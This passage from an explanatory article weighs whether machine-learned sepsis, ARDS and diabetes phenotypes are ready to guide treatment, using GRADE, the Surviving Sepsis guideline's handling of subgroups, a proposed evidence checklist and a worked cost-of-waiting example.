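The sepsis panel followed GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence. A panel first rates its certainty that the estimated effect is close to the true one, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, but the panel can lower the rating for five reasons. The table applies these reasons to a hypothetical recommendation to give less fluid to hyperinflammatory patients with ARDS, based on the reanalysis in which 40% of these patients died with less fluid and 50% with more.

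| Reason to lower certainty | How it applies |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Chance decided who got less fluid, but researchers applied the phenotypes after the trial had ended |
| Inconsistency | A single trial can't show whether the effect recurs |
| Indirectness | Blood proteins define the phenotypes, but most hospitals would have to estimate them from routine data |
| Imprecision | Each phenotype contains only some of the trial's patients |
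| Publication bias | Researchers may not publish reanalyses that find no difference |

A panel could reasonably end up at low or very low certainty, even though the data come from a randomised trial.

The panel then decides how strongly to recommend the treatment. A strong recommendation ("we recommend") means that nearly all patients in the situation should receive it. A conditional one ("we suggest") means that most should, depending on the patient's values, the circumstances and the hospital's resources. The sepsis panel also considered cost and fairness, and at least 80% of the voting members had to agree on each statement. According to Prescott and colleagues, strong recommendations are often better suited to performance measures, which managers use to check whether doctors follow a policy. Under such a measure, a doctor who rightly overrode a wrong phenotype would be counted as failing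 to follow the policy.

The panel strongly recommends giving antibiotics for septic shock immediately, ideally within an hour, even though the evidence is of very low certainty. This is defensible because a delay could kill the patient and a trial that deliberately delayed antibiotics would be hard to justify. The same argument doesn't support treating by phenotype, because a doctor who ignores the phenotype can still give usual care.

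Hospitals may not treat a conditional recommendation as conditional, so it may be a less safe compromise than it seems. PulmCCM's *new sepsis guidelines released*, a critical commentary, describes the campaign's authority as "undiminished by a lack of strong supporting evidence". That is an opinion rather than a measurement, but a panel should assume that some hospitals will turn "we suggest" into a routine order.

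### Whether a subgroup effect is credible

Treatment by phenotype depends on a treatment interaction, meaning that the treatment's effect differs between phenotypes. Researchers often misjudge the evidence for one. Suppose a drug lowers mortality by 6 percentage points in phenotype 1 (95% interval 1 to 11) and by 2 points in phenotype 2 (95% interval from 3 points of harm to 7 of benefit). The benefit is statistically significant only in phenotype 1, but that doesn't justify restricting the drug to those patients. The difference between the two effects is 4 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 11, so the drug may work equally well in both phenotypes.

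A subgroup effect is more credible if the researchers named the subgroup and predicted the direction of the difference before they saw the results. It is also more credible if they tested only a few subgroups and did not use the same data to choose a cut-off, and if other trials found a similar effect. Reanalyses by phenotype usually fail to meet at least the first of these criteria.

The sepsis panel handled its own subgroups cautiously. It chose the steroid subgroups in advance, and the pooled results favoured steroids in all of them except sepsis without shock. In that subgroup the risk ratio for death was 1.09, where a value above 1 means more deaths with steroids. The 95% interval ran from 0.91 to 1.31, which just includes the overall estimate of 0.92, so this exception could be due to chance. The panel suggests steroids only for septic shock, but for all adults who have it, including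 patients like those in the VANISH reanalysis who died more often on hydrocortisone.

The panel's handling of another subgroup finding is a good model for phenotypes. Polymyxin B haemoperfusion filters endotoxin, a bacterial poison, out of the patient's blood. After the EUPHRATES trial, researchers found signs of a benefit in patients with a certain range of endotoxin activity and failure of several organs. The panel still suggests against the treatment for anyone with sepsis, and points to a new trial, Tigris, that tests it in just those patients.

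Panels seem to accept weaker subgroup evidence when it suggests harm. In a vitamin D trial, mortality among the 350 patients with sepsis was 12.4 percentage points higher with a high dose (95% interval 3.2 to 21.6). This result contributed to a panel's suggestion against treating sepsis with vitamin D. Accepting weaker evidence makes sense for an optional drug, since patients lose little if the panel is wrong. Withholding fluid or steroids from a phenotype on similar evidence would be riskier, because both are part of usual care and some of those patients may need them.

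### What current guidelines contain

The 2026 edition of the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* contains 129 statements, none of which recommends choosing a treatment by machine-learned phenotype.

The nearest equivalent is the panel's assessment of new blood tests that measure the body's response to infection, one of which uses AI to combine blood markers with health records. The panel found "insufficient evidence" to recommend for or against them. The tests sort patients into risk categories whose meanings vary by test, and no study had shown that patients do better when doctors use them. These tests estimate whether a patient has sepsis, which doctors can often check later. A phenotype is harder to check, so panels should not hold it to a lower standard.

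Prescott and colleagues call for research "to identify sepsis phenotypes which may benefit from blood purification treatments". Their examples are cut-offs for endotoxin or inflammatory markers rather than clusters.

When the panel does adapt treatment to the patient, it uses features that a doctor can see. After the first fluids, it suggests either a generous or a restrictive approach, depending on factors such as heart failure and whether a monitored bed is available. It suggests balanced crystalloids over saline for everyone except patients with a traumatic brain injury. This limits what hospitals could learn from the trial of the two fluids in group D, the sepsis phenotype with low temperature and blood pressure, because if balanced fluids did better, these patients would receive what the guideline already suggests for them.

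*The evolution of sepsis care* describes recent guidance as a welcome shift toward patient-specific care, and a new consensus definition of refractory septic shock as a step toward "phenotypic stratification". The first point is fair, but the consensus definition is not evidence for machine-learned phenotypes.

For sepsis patients with ARDS, the panel bases its advice on severity. It suggests higher PEEP in moderate to severe ARDS without distinguishing focal from diffuse lung damage, the distinction that guided treatment in the LIVE trial. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine's 2023 ARDS guideline discusses phenotypes but doesn't recommend choosing treatment by them. The American Thoracic Society's 2024 update also relies mainly on severity, and suggests steroids for ARDS regardless of inflammatory phenotype.

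Diabetes guidelines already personalise treatment, but not by cluster. Recent editions of the American Diabetes Association's *Standards of Care* recommend drugs based largely on whether the patient has heart failure, kidney disease or cardiovascular disease, and on the need to lose weight. An international consensus report on precision diabetes medicine, published in 2023, listed the lack of common standards for clinical readiness as a gap and recommended that such standards cover predictive accuracy, cost-effectiveness and fairness, among other things.

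### What a panel should ask for

The following list could serve as such a standard. The last column shows which items existing methods require and which are only inferred from errors that researchers have found in phenotypes.

| Evidence | Why the panel needs it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Replication, patient by patient | Otherwise the label depends on whose data trained the program | Partly existing: GRADE lowers certainty for inconsistent or indirect evidence |
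| A fixed bedside method with a known error rate for each label | The panel can't compare errors with the break-even rate without it | Partly existing: GRADE considers the consequences of wrong test results |
| A treatment interaction confirmed in a trial planned for it | Reanalyses produce false positives | Partly existing: planned subgroups are more credible, but GRADE doesn't always require a new trial |
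| A published edge-case audit | A good average can hide a group that the treatment harms | Inference |
| An instruction for patients who can't be classified | Otherwise staff will use the nearest label | Inference |

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a lower standard for replication in *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension*. They advise treating clusters as hypotheses unless the clusters have been reproduced in other cohorts and linked to plausible biology or clinical outcomes. This is a good rule for research, but a link to outcomes may show only that one group is sicker.

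The panel must fix the method for assigning phenotypes by specifying the variables, units, scaling, centroids and software version. The instruction "Give less fluid in phenotype δ" is not usable if hospitals in Stockholm and Pittsburgh calculate δ differently.

The error rate also affects how large the confirming trial must be. Suppose 30% of patients die, the trial contains equal numbers of two phenotypes, and the treatment effect differs between them by 10 percentage points. A trial with perfect labels would need about 2,600 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 20% of the patients in each group actually belong in the other, the apparent difference shrinks to 6 points and the trial would need about 7,300 patients. Improving the bedside test first could be cheaper than running the larger trial.

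Panels have already considered misclassification in other decisions. Doctors fail to recognise ARDS in about half of the patients who meet its criteria. Partly for this reason, the sepsis panel suggests fairly small breaths, of 6 to 8 mL per kg, even for ventilated patients who don't appear to have ARDS. This treatment does little harm if the diagnosis is wrong. A panel could look for phenotype-based treatments that also do little harm when a patient is assigned the wrong phenotype.

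Panels also have a precedent for publishing where a method fails. A pulse oximeter, the clip that estimates blood oxygen through the skin, can miss a dangerously low level. One study found that this happened nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. In its remark on measuring oxygen, the panel warns that the device is less accurate in people with darker skin, in shock, and at very high or low readings. An edge-case audit would let a panel write a similar remark about a phenotype.

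To be useful, the audit must include patients whose data are statistical outliers. Ang, Chia and colleagues (2025) removed such patients before clustering in *Unsupervised Machine Learning in Identification of Septic Shock Phenotypes*. This may make the clusters more stable, but hospitals still have to treat these patients, so the panel would need to know which label they receive.

The sepsis guideline already contains instructions for uncertain cases. It classifies suspected sepsis as definite, probable, possible or unlikely. For patients without shock, the panel recommends antibiotics within about an hour if sepsis is definite or probable. If sepsis is only possible, the panel suggests a quick investigation, and antibiotics within three hours if the concern remains. A panel recommending treatment by phenotype could similarly tell doctors to give an unclassified patient usual care, order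 the missing test and recalculate the phenotype.

### How sepsis, ARDS and diabetes compare

"Partial" in the fourth row means that researchers have measured how many labels are uncertain or unstable, not that clinicians have read the charts.

| Evidence | Sepsis: the four SENECA phenotypes | ARDS: the two inflammatory phenotypes | Type 2 diabetes: the Swedish groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Poor: kappa of 0.32 to 0.40 at three European sites | Fairly good across several trials, with doubts about the dividing line in Thailand | Good for the severe insulin-deficient group, mixed for the others |
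| Bedside method and error rate | Uses routine data, but has no known error rate | Bedside models exist, but their error against the protein tests is unsettled | Needs insulin or C-peptide; only 58% kept their group with the Swedish centroids |
| Interaction in a planned trial | No, only reanalyses and simulations | No, only reanalyses; PANTHER is under way | No, but reanalysed randomised data show an effect on blood sugar |
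| Edge-case audit | Partial: 59% of Stockholm patients change label between models | Partial: researchers have studied filled-in values and changes over time | Partial: 57% of Emirati patients overlap groups |
| Instruction for unclassified patients | None: everyone goes to the nearest centroid | None: a cut-off of 0.5 labels everyone | None for borderline patients, though antibody tests first remove autoimmune diabetes |

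None of the three meets every requirement on the list. The sepsis phenotypes are furthest from doing so because they fail at the first step. Yoon and colleagues conclude that they may not suit "universal clinical application in their current form", and note that their doubts affect guidelines. The ARDS phenotypes have the best chance of meeting the requirements soon, since a trial is already testing drugs in patients with these phenotypes. The diabetes groups come closest on treatment effects. Their main problem, which the list doesn't cover, is that a few simple measurements predicted the response better than the groups did.

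### Using phenotypes before they guide treatment

Supporters of phenotypes can use them in trials before a panel recommends treatment by phenotype. In *Innovation in sepsis trials*, David, Leone and colleagues (2026) think sepsis trials have largely failed, probably because the patients differ so much, and discuss better ways to group patients. *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes* supports using phenotypes for enrichment, which means selecting trial participants who are more likely to die or to respond to the drug, but not yet for prescribing.

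Enrichment can save a lot of time because the trial needs fewer participants. If a drug prevents a fifth of deaths, a trial needs about 6,400 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit when mortality is 10%, but about 1,100 when mortality is 40%. A wrong label does less harm in a trial than in routine care, because participants have consented, the drug is assigned at random, and a safety committee can stop the trial. An ordinary severity score could also find high-risk patients, so a phenotype adds most when there is reason to expect that patients who have it will respond differently to the drug.

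Using phenotypes for prognosis is harder to defend. Ang and colleagues divided 10,462 patients with septic shock into two clusters and called for "phenotype-guided risk stratification", but hospital mortality was 15.4% in one cluster and 15.8% in the other. The organ-failure scores, 7.05 and 6.76, differed significantly only because the study was so large. If the scores follow bell curves, a random patient from the higher-scoring cluster would score higher than a random patient from the other about 52% of the time. One cluster was also mostly men and the other mostly women, which may explain part of the difference in creatinine, since men usually have higher values. Ang and colleagues also recommend personalised treatment, although they tested no treatment.

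Critics of phenotypes would rather treat one "treatable trait" at a time, meaning a single measurable feature that a specific treatment can address. ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, a trial with 1,467 patients in its main analysis, adjusted treatment for septic shock to capillary refill time, which is how quickly colour returns to a pressed fingertip. It compared pairs of patients first by death, then by time on life support, then by length of stay. Patients whose treatment was adjusted this way did better 1.16 times as often as they did worse (95% interval 1.02 to 1.33). The benefit may be small, but the trial tested the whole approach of measuring the trait and adjusting treatment to it, and a nurse can repeat the measurement within minutes.

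Individual predictions, the other alternative to phenotypes, need the same scrutiny. In one model of how patients respond to different oxygen levels, those with sepsis appeared to do better with more oxygen. Across ten trials with 24,022 patients, there were about 7 more deaths per 1,000 patients with lower oxygen targets (interval 4 fewer to 18 more). The panel described the model's analysis as retrospective, with few sepsis patients. The panel accepts either a higher or a lower target while a trial of 40,000 patients continues. Treatable traits seem the best starting point when one trait explains the response, because doctors can check a trait more easily than a cluster or a prediction.

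### The cost of waiting

Waiting also leads to deaths if a phenotype really identifies the right treatment. *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* lists therapies guided by a patient's immune profile among those that still need validation. Even after a successful trial, patients may have to wait for the next edition of the guideline. The sepsis panel had already finished its recommendations when ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 appeared, so the panel could only describe the result.

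A hypothetical example shows when waiting for a trial is worthwhile. Suppose 10,000 patients a year could receive treatment by phenotype. This would save 300 lives a year if the phenotype is valid and cause 200 additional deaths a year if it is not. A trial would take four years to determine whether it is valid.

| Policy over ten years | Expected lives saved if the phenotype has a 50% chance of being valid |
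|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no trial | 500 |
| Wait for the trial, then adopt only if it succeeds | 900 |

Adopting the phenotypes now, without a trial, would be better than waiting for one only if they had more than about a 63% chance of being valid. If the trial could go ahead anyway, that threshold would fall to 40%. Much of the harm from early adoption therefore comes from losing the trial, because doctors may refuse to randomise patients once a guideline recommends a treatment.

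The danger of early use also depends on the disease. A patient with diabetes who gets a less suitable drug will usually have a disappointing blood test some months later and can switch, whereas a patient in septic shock may die before anyone corrects the label.

For now, the best choice for sepsis and ARDS is probably to recommend treatment by phenotype only within research. The sepsis panel took a similar position on the new blood tests, calling it reasonable for hospitals to use them while studying their effect on patients. A panel could also commit to reviewing its recommendation within a few months of the result of a named trial, such as PANTHER for ARDS.
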